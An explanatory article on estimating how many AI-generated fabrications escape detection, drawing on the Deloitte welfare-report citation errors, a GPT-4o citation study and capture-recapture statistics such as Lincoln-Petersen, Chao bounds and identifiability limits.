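# Estimating how many AI fabrications go undetected

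## Why the number of fabrications caught does not reveal the number missed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting what is likely to come next. The result sometimes includes a made-up book, quotation or figure, written in the same confident prose as everything else. People who publish or act on such text therefore check it, some with the help of other AI systems. Checking gives a count of the fabrications found, but anyone who relies on the text afterwards needs to know how many were missed.

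A fabrication is a statement, source, quotation or figure that an AI system invented and presented as real. The everyday word is "hallucination", but the programmer Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, relays the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield's complaint that people now use it for any error or imperfect summary. A model that correctly summarises a web page containing a mistake has repeated an error, not fabricated one.

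A checker is a person, an AI model or a program that inspects output and flags suspected fabrications. A false alarm is a flag on something real or correct. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are actual fabrications. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall or sensitivity, is the share of all fabrications that the checker flags. Prevalence is the share of all output that is fabricated, caught or not.

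Suppose a checker raises 200 flags, and somebody follows up every one and confirms 180. Precision is 180/200, or 90 percent, and the other 20 flags were false alarms. All of that is open to view. The catch rate is not, because its denominator is the total number of fabrications, found and unfound. By definition:

real fabrications caught = total fabrications × catch rate

The 180 fabrications caught equal the total number of fabrications multiplied by the catch rate. Both of those are unknown, so the count alone cannot determine either. If the catch rate was 90 percent, there were 200 fabrications and 20 were missed. At 45 percent, there were 400 and 220 were missed, and at 10 percent, there were 1,800 and 1,620 were missed. The count tells us that there were at least 180 fabrications, but very little else. High precision doesn't help, because a checker who flags only glaring cases will nearly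 always be right and may still miss most fabrications.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. If the number of fabrications caught drops from 180 to 90 after an organisation switches to a newer model, the new model may fabricate half as often, or it may fabricate just as often but more plausibly, so that the checker's catch rate has halved.

### How one reader noticed the Deloitte fabrications

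In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers on welfare. Deloitte's 237-page, A$440,000 report appeared in July 2025. In a letter later released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its team had used generative AI shortly before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, Deloitte wrote, but "not all were identified". Its chief executive conceded in an apology that the firm had not followed appropriate review processes (Deloitte 2025). The fact that staff had caught some errors was no sign that few remained.

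The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also checked the draft. Emails it released under freedom-of-information law list twelve problems an official found on 1 July. Nine concern broken links and three concern page numbers. None concerns an invented work, though some of the inventions may not have been added until the following days.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, was the one who noticed. He found a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. Its title seemed outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that he instantly knew it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous. "I would've studied that book if it existed," he says in the Australian Financial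 Review's *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors* (2025).

The reasoning in that remark is that the book did not exist, because Rudge would have known of it if it did. That was true of Rudge, but nearly everyone else would not have known. To a reader outside the field, the citation looked sound because it gave a real scholar, a publisher that had brought out an earlier book of hers, a year and page numbers. The first press enquiry, reproduced in a second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, listed three more citations of the same kind that an outsider had no reason to question: a second non-existent Crawford book; an article by Carolyn Adams, supposedly in a 2012 issue of a real law journal, complete with volume, issue and pages; and an article by Terry Carney with the right author, journal, volume and year but the wrong title.

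An outsider would not have questioned the quotation from a judge either. The report attributed two sentences on the burden of proving a welfare debt to "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, and the orders had no such paragraphs. But the sentences read like an ordinary statement of legal principle, so a reader had to open the orders to discover the fabrication.

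The number of known errors kept changing. On 22 August, the day of the first enquiry, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. The question about the judge's words, which were in the body of the report, came five days later. Rudge counted up to 20 errors. The department then checked each reference, and the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (2025) reported that 59 were potentially inaccurate. Deloitte supplied a corrected version in September. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February 2026.

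The 59 flags represent fewer than 59 separate fabrications, because seven concern the same non-existent Crawford book and others concern trifles, such as a policy document that had since been updated. The lookup also missed errors. In five footnotes, the report cited an Ombudsman's investigation as "Report No 3" when it was No 2. Whoever compiled the table flagged the mistake in three of them and marked the other two accurate. That is a catch rate of 60 percent on one trivial error, and it can be calculated only because the same error recurred.

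In October the Department of Finance asked Deloitte what it had done to make sure that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to a press report reposted by amediadragon (2025). A month later, Semafor's *Deloitte faces new scrutiny over suspected AI-generated mistakes* (2025) reported that a Canadian province had asked the firm to review another report from the same year, after a local publication found a handful of inaccurate citations in it. Neither discovery shows how many other reports contain errors that no one has caught.

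### Fabrication can rise where detection falls

Deloitte's in-house AI platform ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether that model invents more sources on less familiar subjects. In June 2025 they had it write six literature reviews, two each on major depression (heavily studied), binge eating disorder (less studied) and body dysmorphic disorder (least studied). For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments. The researchers then searched for every citation in Google Scholar and several other databases, and finally checked the relevant journal issue by hand.

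Of 176 citations, 35 (20 percent) were to works that do not exist. The share was 6 percent for major depression (4 of 68), 28 percent for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). Linardon and colleagues suggest that topics with little written about them also appear less in the training data, so the model has less to retrieve.

These samples are small. Even if every citation is an independent draw, 4 fabrications in 68 citations are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 14 percent, and 14 in 48 with a rate of about 18 to 43 percent. That independence is doubtful, since the citations came in six batches, one output per prompt, and a second run might have gone differently. Narrowing the topic had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the specialised review had far more fabrications than the general one (11 of 24 against 6 of 36),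 while for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher share (10 of 31 against 4 of 17). GPT-4o is also several generations old, so the percentages don't show how often current models invent sources. The gap between the well-studied disorder and the other two is still evidence that fabrication can depend heavily on subject.

A checker like Rudge, who works from knowledge of the literature, will do best on depression, which has a large and widely known literature, and worst on body dysmorphic disorder, which is more obscure and where GPT-4o fabricated the most. Linardon and colleagues did not test whether readers would notice the fake references, so the catch rates used here, 80 percent on depression and 20 percent on body dysmorphic disorder, are assumptions. Per hundred citations, the depression review contains 6 fabrications, of which the checker catches about 5 and misses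 1. The body dysmorphic disorder review contains 29, of which the checker catches about 6 and misses 23. The two reviews would look about equally reliable to someone who saw only the number of catches, even though the second has some twenty times as many undetected fabrications.

Fabrications on obscure subjects are not always harder to catch. A specialist may read the text, as eventually happened with Deloitte's report, and some checkers are more suspicious of obscure references than familiar ones. But a low count on an obscure subject is weak evidence that the text contains few fabrications, because poor detection would also produce a low count.

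### Checking from memory, by lookup and by recomputation

How much a checker misses depends on the way the checking is done, and each way has its own blind spot.

Checking from memory means comparing a claim with what the checker already knows. It is fast, and it found the Crawford book. It fails on subjects the checker has never learned about, and on inventions that agree with what the checker has learned. In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article that had quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. According to the editors' note that Willison reproduces, an AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. A reader who knew those views well might have found the quotation more convincing.

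Checking by lookup means searching for the source in a catalogue, a database or the original document. It needs no expertise, but the result depends on what the checker looks up. In the citations that Linardon and colleagues collected, GPT-4o gave a DOI, the permanent code that should lead to a publication, for 33 of its 35 invented references. Twelve of those codes were dead, and 21 led to real papers on unrelated matters. A program that tested only whether each code worked would have caught 12 of the 35 (34 percent). A stricter program that also compared the linked paper with the citation would have caught all 33 (94 percent). But it would also have flagged 51 real works to which GPT-4o had attached a wrong code, so 33 of its 84 flagged citations would have been invented, a precision of 39 percent.

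A title search can show that a source exists, but not that it supports the claim, so it would have passed every real work on the new reference list in Deloitte's reissued report. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that two academics questioned whether the report's citations of their own work were relevant, and feared that the firm had replaced non-existent works with real ones that had little bearing on the subject. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025), Rudge said that five or more real references had replaced a single fake one, which suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on any particular source.

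The public cannot check some sources at all. Several of Deloitte's footnotes cite interview records "held on file". The department's table lists these entries as "Accurate", some with a note that the records are not publicly available. The official who filled in the table may have had access to them, but members of the public do not, so they could not tell a real interview record from an invented one.

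Checking by recomputation, such as running the code or redoing the sum, is very good at exposing calls to software functions that do not exist, because the program stops with an error when it reaches the call. With figures, it can catch faulty arithmetic but not faulty inputs. The abstract of the citation study contains an example, apparently an ordinary slip. It gives the share of error-free references among the real ones on body dysmorphic disorder as 20 of 34, or 59 percent. The division is correct, but the results table lists 3 error-free references for one review and 7 for the other, which makes 10 of 34, or 29 percent. A checker who recomputed only the percentage would have passed the wrong number. If a model had invented the table too, redoing the arithmetic would not have revealed it.

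### A running example

A made-up case with known numbers allows a fair comparison of methods for estimating what checkers miss. In this case, 10,000 passages of AI-written text contain 400 fabrications, at most one per passage, so prevalence is 4 percent. Two checkers read every passage. Each has a 0.8 probability of catching any one of the 200 fabrications about familiar matters, and a 0.2 probability of catching any one of the 100 about unfamiliar matters. The last 100 are uncatchable, which means neither checker could recognise them by any means in use, such as an invented interview that exists only "on file". Within each group, the two checkers succeed or fail independently of each other. Someone confirms every flag, so false alarms are excluded.

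| Kind of fabrication | Number present | Chance that a checker catches it | Caught by one checker, on average | Missed by that checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| Uncatchable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 0.45 overall | 180 | 220 |

Each checker catches 180 fabrications on average, typically varying by about seven either way from one reading to the next. Neither checker knows that there are 400 fabrications or that the overall catch rate is 45 percent. Their catches make that rate look higher than it is, because 160 of the 180 come from the familiar half of the fabrications, where they catch 80 percent. A checker who took 80 percent as the overall rate would divide 180 by 0.8 and estimate 225 fabrications in total, with 45 missed, when the true number missed is 220.

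Three main methods improve on that guess. Capture-recapture compares the two checkers' lists and estimates the total from how many fabrications appear on both. The planted-error method adds known fabrications to the text and uses the share that a checker finds to estimate the catch rate. An audit compares the checker's verdicts with the truth in cases that somebody has settled independently.

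## What the overlap between checkers can and cannot show

Biologists devised capture-recapture to count animals they could not count one by one. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, let them go and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population. With AI-written text, the fabrications the first checker finds are the marked fish, and those the second checker finds are the second batch.

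### From two lists to a total

Let N be the total number of fabrications, p1 and p2 the two checkers' catch rates, n1 and n2 the numbers they catch, and m the number that appear on both lists. By the definition of a catch rate, on average:

n1 = N × p1 and n2 = N × p2

Suppose also that the checkers are independent, so that the second is no more likely to catch a fabrication the first caught than one the first missed. Then both catch a given fabrication with probability p1 × p2, and on average:

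m = N × p1 × p2

Multiplying the equations for n1 and n2 and dividing by the equation for m cancels both catch rates:

n1 × n2 / m = (N × p1) × (N × p2) / (N × p1 × p2) = N

The left-hand side contains only quantities that anyone can count. Statisticians call it the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, after two biologists who used it to estimate duck and fish populations.

Of the n1 fabrications that the first checker caught, the second caught m, so m/n1 estimates the second checker's catch rate. Dividing n2 by that rate gives the formula's estimate of the total. This estimate is wrong if the fabrications the first checker caught are easier to catch than the rest.

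With small overlaps the formula is erratic, and with no overlap it divides by zero. In 1951 Douglas Chapman published a version for small samples:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's form removes most of the bias but little of the instability. If two checkers catch 20 fabrications each and have 4 in common, its estimate of the total is 87. With 2 in common the estimate is 146, and with 6 it is 62. The variance grows roughly as the inverse cube of the overlap, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) note in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

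The estimate is reliable only under five conditions:

- The set of fabrications is fixed. Both checkers must read the same version of the text. Notes on Deloitte's draft and notes on its published report would not qualify.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell exactly which finds are the same.
- Neither list contains false alarms.
- The checkers work independently, without conferring or seeing each other's flags.
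- In at least one of the two searches, every fabrication has the same chance of capture.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter version of the last condition, in which every member of the population has the same chance of being found in each search. With two lists, this needs to be true of only one search. If the second checker is equally likely to catch every fabrication, the first checker's finds are a fair test of the second, even if they are heavily skewed toward certain kinds of fabrication.

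### The estimate in the running example

Each checker in the running example catches 180 fabrications on average. Both catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 = 128 of the familiar ones and 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 of the unfamiliar ones, so m = 132. Together they find 180 + 180 − 132 = 228 different fabrications. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is:

180 × 180 / 132 = 245

Chapman's form also gives 245. This estimate implies that about 17 fabrications escaped both checkers, when the actual number was 172. It also puts each checker's catch rate at 132/180, or 73 percent, although the true rate is 45 percent.

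The usual 95 percent confidence interval is narrow, from about 234 to 256, but it accounts only for chance and assumes that all five conditions hold. The checkers here don't confer, and nobody has mismatched a find or raised a false alarm. The error comes entirely from the failure of the last condition, because some fabrications are easier to catch than others, and the same ones are easier for both checkers.

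### Shared and complementary knowledge

To see how large the error can be in general, let p1 and p2 now stand for the two checkers' chances of catching one particular fabrication, and let E denote the average over all fabrications, caught or not. If the checkers don't confer, then on average n1 = N × E(p1), n2 = N × E(p2) and m = N × E(p1p2). Putting these into the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives, for large samples:

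estimate / true total = E(p1) × E(p2) / E(p1p2)

In the running example, E(p1) and E(p2) are both 0.45, and E(p1p2) is 132/400, or 0.33. The ratio E(p1)E(p2)/E(p1p2) is 0.2025/0.33, or about 0.61, and multiplying the unrounded ratio by 400 gives about 245.

The denominator equals E(p1) × E(p2) plus the covariance of the two chances. The covariance is positive if the fabrications that are easy for one checker to catch tend to be easy for the other. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the checks were independent, so the estimate is too low. Having the checkers work separately does not fix this, because two lawyers with the same training will still recognise many of the same invented cases.

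Language models can share weaknesses too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models graded text against written criteria. On 84 items where a different kind of model had confidently disagreed with the reference label, the language models repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against 120.7 expected. On one dataset they repeated no more errors than expected, so the dependence varies with the material. Grading is a different task from spotting fabrications, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that two AI checkers are independent just because different companies built them.

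If the checkers know different things, the formula overestimates the total instead. Suppose a text contains 200 invented legal references and 200 invented medical ones. A lawyer catches 80 percent of the legal ones and 20 percent of the medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Each catches 200, but only 64 appear on both lists, so the estimate is 200 × 200 / 64 = 625, when the true total is 400. Together they found 336 fabrications and missed 64, but the formula implies that they missed 289.

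The two biases can also cancel. If there were another 225 fabrications that neither the lawyer nor the doctor could recognise, their lists would stay the same, but the estimate of 625 would be exactly right.

Making a separate estimate for each group of fabrications helps when difficulty varies between groups but is roughly even within each. In the running example, this gives 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 familiar fabrications and 20 × 20 / 4 = 100 unfamiliar ones. The total of 300 includes every fabrication that either checker could have caught. Differences in difficulty among these therefore account for about 55 of the original shortfall of 155, and the fabrications that neither checker could catch account for the other 100.

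The estimate for the unfamiliar group is imprecise, though, because it rests on an overlap of only four. Its confidence interval runs from about 33 to 141, and the lower end is below the 36 already found. Sorting also requires knowing which groupings matter, and fabrications aren't labeled by how familiar their subject is to the checkers.

### False alarms and faulty matching

The estimates so far assume that every flag on both lists is correct. Suppose that nobody had confirmed the flags in the running example, and that each checker had raised 20 false alarms on top of its 180 real finds. If the false alarms are all different, the estimate rises to 200 × 200 / 132 = 303. If both checkers raise the same 20, the overlap rises to 152 and the estimate is 200 × 200 / 152 = 263. Both figures are closer to the true total of 400 than the original estimate was, but only because the false alarms partly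 offset another error that makes the estimate too low.

Ecologists have the same trouble when they identify animals by their DNA. A laboratory error creates a "ghost", an animal that does not exist, so nobody will catch it again. Ghosts lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap.

Takamatsu and colleagues calculated the size of this effect when one list is complete and correct. If C is the length of the complete list, T is the length of the other list, and M is the number of correct entries on that other list, the estimate is C × T / M. This exceeds the true total C by a factor of T/M, which is one divided by the precision of the imperfect list, regardless of that list's catch rate.

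The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a program of some 17 million lines, illustrates the formula. In a sample of its modules, the compiler recorded 74,660 uses of a definition from another file. A simple text search proposed 14,704, of which 12,025 were real, a precision of 82 percent. The formula then gave an estimate of about 91,300, or 1.22 times the true count, with a 95 percent interval of 90,654 to 91,930. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it lies far above the true count. This inflation follows from the algebra, but the experiment does show how imprecise a plausible automatic search can be.

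Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. If one checker marks an invented footnote and the other marks the sentence it supports, a program may count one fabrication as two. If this happens to 13 of the 132 shared finds in the running example, the estimate rises from 245 to 272. Treating two different fabrications as the same one increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Before comparing lists, people also have to agree on whether a non-existent book cited seven times, as in Deloitte's report, counts as one fabrication or seven. Exact identifiers help. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) studied AI agents whose logs had lost records. In one set of simulations, 95 percent intervals contained the true count 95 percent of the time when the program matched records by exact identifiers, but only 40 percent of the time when it matched them by what the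 action had done, and nothing in the output showed that the intervals were unreliable.

### What a third checker adds

Two checkers sort fabrications into four groups: those caught by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The counts for the three observed groups are just enough to estimate each checker's catch rate and the total number of fabrications, but not to also test whether the checkers are independent. Three checkers produce eight groups, seven of them observed, which is enough to estimate some of the dependence between checkers.

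The standard tool is a log-linear model. It expresses the logarithm of the expected number in each group as a sum of terms, one for each checker and, if needed, one for each pair of checkers who tend to catch the same things. Write n110 for the number caught by the first two checkers but not the third, n001 for the number caught by the third alone, and so on. With all three pair terms included, the model estimates the missing group as:

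n000 = n111 × n100 × n010 × n001 / (n110 × n101 × n011)

Suppose the running example had a third checker with the same chances as the other two. On average, all three would catch 103.2 fabrications, each pair would catch 28.8 that the third misses, and each checker alone would catch 19.2, for about 247 distinct fabrications. The formula gives an estimate of 103.2 × 19.2³ / 28.8³ = 31 missed, for a total of 278. A model that treats the three checkers as independent gives a total of only 253. The pair terms account for much of the effect of unequal catchability, but the estimate of 31 missed is still far below the true number, 153.

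Another model allows two similar checkers to depend on each other but treats the third as independent of both. Theodoro used it for two kinds of telemetry log that could lose the same records and a different kind of record that showed the system's final state. The model amounts to merging the two similar checkers' lists and applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the merged list and the third list. For fabrications, the third checker might look sources up while the other two work from memory. The model helps little in the running example, where it estimates a total of 255, because the third checker has the same gaps in knowledge as the first two.

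Extra terms also make an estimate less stable. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) prefer to keep all the terms that the data can support and accept the wider interval. They quote a 1972 warning by the statistician Stephen Fienberg that a model with few terms has a smaller variance, but one with too few can be so biased that the calculated variance is meaningless. However, an interval can be too wide to be useful. Theodoro mentions an attempt to count label errors with language-model judges in which the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

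Anne Chao took a more modest approach in 1987, with an estimate that works as a lower bound when some individuals are harder to catch than others. Let t be the number of checkers, f1 the number of fabrications that exactly one of them caught, and f2 the number that exactly two caught. In the form for a fixed number of checkers, the bound is:

number missed ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f1² / (2 × f2)

If all fabrications were equally easy to catch, the numbers caught twice, once and never would follow a fixed progression, and the bound would equal the expected number missed. If difficulty varies, more are never caught than the progression predicts. For three checkers in the running example, f1 is 57.6 and f2 is 86.4, so they missed at least 13 and the total is at least 260. When only two checkers are used and they catch equal numbers, Chao's bound equals the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. So for checkers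 with similar knowledge, the 245 from two lists is better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

The bound requires each fabrication to be equally hard for every checker to detect. The lawyer and the doctor don't meet that condition, so Chao's formula would give a lower bound of 289 missed fabrications, when they had missed 64.

| Method, applied to the running example | Estimated total | Estimated number missed | Number actually missed |
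|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers, Lincoln-Petersen | 245 | 17 | 172 |
| Two checkers, familiar and unfamiliar finds estimated separately | 300 | 72 | 172 |
| Three checkers, treated as independent | 253 | 6 | 153 |
| Three checkers, log-linear model with all pair terms | 278 | 31 | 153 |
| Three checkers, Chao's lower bound | at least 260 | at least 13 | 153 |

More complex models represent unequal catchability directly. A latent class model assumes that the fabrications fall into a few hidden groups, each with its own catch rates, and infers the groups from the overlaps. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that the data can determine such a model only if there are at least twice as many checkers as groups. Separating familiar from unfamiliar fabrications without labels would therefore take at least four checkers. Other models let catchability vary continuously. In the running example, none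 of these models or the methods in the table would estimate more than the 300 catchable fabrications, except by accident.

### Why the lists cannot settle the total

That ceiling has a short proof. Suppose a text of 100,000 passages contains the same 300 catchable fabrications as before, plus some number U of uncatchable ones. No checker ever flags an uncatchable fabrication, so every possible set of lists is as probable when U is 100 as when U is 10,000. An estimate is calculated from the lists, so each value it could take is also equally probable in both cases. But the true total is 400 in the first case and 10,300 in the second, and no estimate can usually be close to the true total in both. Adding checkers doesn't change this unless one of them can recognise fabrications that the others cannot.

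Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, observes that analysts generally dismiss this difficulty by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. That may be acceptable when estimating fish populations, but an invented interview in an AI-written report misleads anyone who relies on it, whether or not a checker could have exposed it.

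Estimating only the number of catchable fabrications does not solve the problem either, because some of them may be very hard to catch. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that when catchability varies, the data do not determine the population size unless the analyst imposes conditions. One candidate condition was that every individual has at least some minimum chance of capture, but Link showed that this is not enough.

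Link's counterexample has six searches and two possible populations. In one, the chance of capture per search is spread evenly across individuals between 0.0085 and 0.76. In the other, there are three groups, with chances of about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69. In both, every individual has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at least once. The two populations produce captures with exactly the same probabilities, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Yet if the searches find 100 individuals, the number missed is about 22 under the even spread and about 15 under the three groups.

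A second example has five searches and compares two smooth curves that statisticians commonly use for this purpose, the beta and the logit-normal. The captures they predict differ only in the third decimal place, but for every 100 individuals found, one curve implies 83 missed and the other 156. Link had warned in an earlier paper, *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003), that even very large samples would not separate reasonable models that imply quite different totals.

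Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied with a criterion for when the total is identifiable within a chosen family of curves. An analyst who knows that catchability follows a beta curve, for instance, can estimate the total. But there is no obvious reason why the detectability of invented citations should follow one curve rather than another, and the analyst can't tell from the lists which curve is right. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments*, left the curve unspecified and found that one standard kind of estimate then converges to a lower bound on the undetected share.

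Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues treat this as a missing-data problem. The lists show how many fabrications each combination of checkers caught. Estimating how many they all missed requires an assumption that links the missed fabrications to the caught ones, which the paper calls an identifying assumption. With two lists, the usual assumption is that the odds of the first checker catching a fabrication are the same whether or not the second caught it. With three, it is that the association between any two checkers is the same among the fabrications the third caught as among those the third missed. Both assumptions involve fabrications that no checker caught, so a good fit to the caught ones is no evidence for either.

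The choice of rule can change the estimate a great deal. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues re-analysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together named 4,400 people. They argued that two of the lists, compiled from interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were plausibly independent. The first had 1,528 names, the second had 685, and 108 were on both. Assuming independence, the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691 deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 8,074 to 11,308. An earlier analysis had used the standard log-linear assumption for four lists, which is hard to put into words and even harder to defend. On the same data, that assumption gives an estimate of 16,941, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise analysts who cannot justify any identifying assumption not to publish an estimate.

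### Bringing in outside information

A less drastic course is to say how strong the dependence might be and report the range of totals that follows. For two lists, Sun and colleagues measure dependence with an odds ratio. It compares the odds that the second checker catches a fabrication the first caught with the odds for a fabrication the first missed. Independence corresponds to a ratio of 1. In terms of the counts:

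number missed = odds ratio × (n1 − m) × (n2 − m) / m

In the running example, the last part of the formula is 48 × 48 / 132 = 17.5. If the analyst assumes that the odds ratio lies between 1 and 5, the number missed lies between 17 and 87, and the total between 245 and 315. Sampling error widens the range. The true odds ratio is 9.9, mainly because of the uncatchable fabrications, so this range misses the true total of 400, though it includes the number of catchable fabrications, 300.

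With three lists, the bound applies to the term that the standard log-linear model leaves out. Allowing that term to halve or double the estimated number missed, 31, gives a total between 262 and 308. Such a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but its limits have to come from outside the lists. In the Kosovo data, moderate dependence (an odds ratio of about 1.4 instead of 1) raises the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942, which is outside the original confidence interval.

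Another remedy is to design one of the searches so that the equal-chance condition must hold. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, did this for recurrences of breast cancer in Atlanta. Hospital reports had flagged some recurrences, with some false alarms among them. The researchers drew 200 patients at random from the registry and had trained staff establish from the medical records whether each patient's cancer had returned. Because chance decided who was in the sample, a case that the hospitals had missed was as likely to be in it as one they had flagged. The sample also revealed the precision of the hospital flags. Their estimate, in the terms used here, is:

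total = precision × number flagged + (missed fabrications in the sample / share of the text sampled)

Suppose someone draws 1,000 of the 10,000 passages in the running example at random and correctly identifies every fabrication among them. On average the sample contains 40 fabrications, of which the first checker caught 18 and missed 22. Adding the 180 fabrications that the first checker caught overall to an estimated 22/0.1 = 220 missed gives 400, the correct total, though chance would typically move the estimate by about 45 in either direction. Random selection accounts for some fabrications being harder to catch than others, but the person examining the sample must still be able to recognise them. If that person also misses the uncatchable fabrications, they find only 12 of the 22 and the estimate falls to 300.

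### When nobody recorded the overlap

Sometimes two checkers report only how many fabrications they found in each document, not which ones. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that an estimate is still possible if the checkers have examined many documents. Both checkers tend to find more fabrications in documents that contain more than usual, so how closely their counts move together gives some information about the overlap.

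Let R1 and R2 be the two checkers' counts for a document. Suppose that the true number per document follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when events occur independently at a constant average rate, and that the checkers are independent, each with a constant catch rate. The covariance of the counts then equals the average number of fabrications that both checkers catch, and:

average fabrications per document = average of R1 × average of R2 / covariance of R1 and R2

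The method needs a lot of documents to give a precise estimate. In simulations with a true average of 10 defects per item and catch rates of 40 and 70 percent, the estimates averaged 10.5 (standard deviation 2.5) with 100 items and 10.1 (standard deviation 1.0) with 500. Gadrich and Katriel also give a more precise estimator, which requires numerical calculation.

The Poisson assumption is a serious problem for AI-written text, because fabrication rates can differ as much between subjects as they did in the citation study by Linardon and colleagues. For example, a collection of reviews with 100 references each might be half on depression, averaging 6 fabrications per review, and half on body dysmorphic disorder, averaging 29. The overall average would be 17.5. But the difference between subjects would make the two checkers' counts rise and fall together far more than they would under a Poisson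 distribution, so the formula would give an average of about 2. That estimate would be obviously wrong, since a checker that catches half of the fabrications would find nearly 9 per review. A smaller difference between subjects would produce an underestimate that looked plausible.

### Why unseen-species estimators answer another question

Ecologists also estimate how many species they have yet to encounter, and the mathematics looks similar. If an expedition records many species only once, it has probably missed many more. Good-Turing estimators quantify this. In the simplest form, the number of new species expected from doubling the sample is the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on.

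In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a refined version, called KnowSum, to language models. They prompted each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. A program looked up the answers in Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sources, discarded those it could not verify, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up. ChatGPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems, and they estimated that it would reach a total of 1,189 if the prompting continued for a hundred times as long.

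The difference of 487 is the number of real theorems the model had not yet named, not an estimate of the fabrications the lookup missed. Before estimating, KnowSum discards the fabrications it catches, and any it misses go into the 702 as knowledge. If the model named the same invented theorem fifty times and the lookup passed it every time, the estimator would treat it as a familiar item, and it would add nothing to the 487.

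KnowSum counts how often the model produces the same item, whereas capture-recapture counts how often different checkers catch the same fabrication. Applying KnowSum to the rejected theorems instead of the verified ones would forecast how many more invented names the model would produce and the lookup would reject. The forecast would still leave out every invention that the lookup accepts.

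## Tests of overlap estimates where the true count was known

The error in an overlap estimate depends on the checkers and the material, so it has to be measured by comparing the estimate with the true count in cases where that count is known. Software engineers have done this with requirements documents whose mistakes were already known.

### Software inspections

In a software inspection, several people separately read a document, such as a list of requirements for a new program, and note the defects. In 1992 Stephen Eick and four colleagues applied capture-recapture to the notes from 13 review sessions. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Eick's group asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors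 said they did. That is weak support, because inspectors who have overlooked a defect have no reason to think it is there.

Two members of the group, Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, tested the method by simulation in 1993. They argued that real reviews could not test it, since nobody can control how hard each defect is to find. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, reports their main advice to group defects by difficulty, which raised the estimate in the running example from 245 to 300. Grouping works only if every group includes some defects that more than one reviewer found.

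Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on real readings of documents with known defects. The readings came from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals inspected four requirements documents. One was for a cash machine, one for a parking garage and two for satellite ground software. The experimenters had put back defects that the writers had originally made or that later development had exposed. They revised the documents between the experiments, which gave eight versions with 15 to 29 defects each. Six to eight people read each version. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size from each version's readers, including 139 pairs, and compared the estimate from each team's readings with the known number of defects.

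| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes equally hard defects and equally able inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Assumes equally hard defects, lets inspectors differ | −45% | −34% |
| Jackknife (lets defects differ in difficulty) | −52% | −28% |

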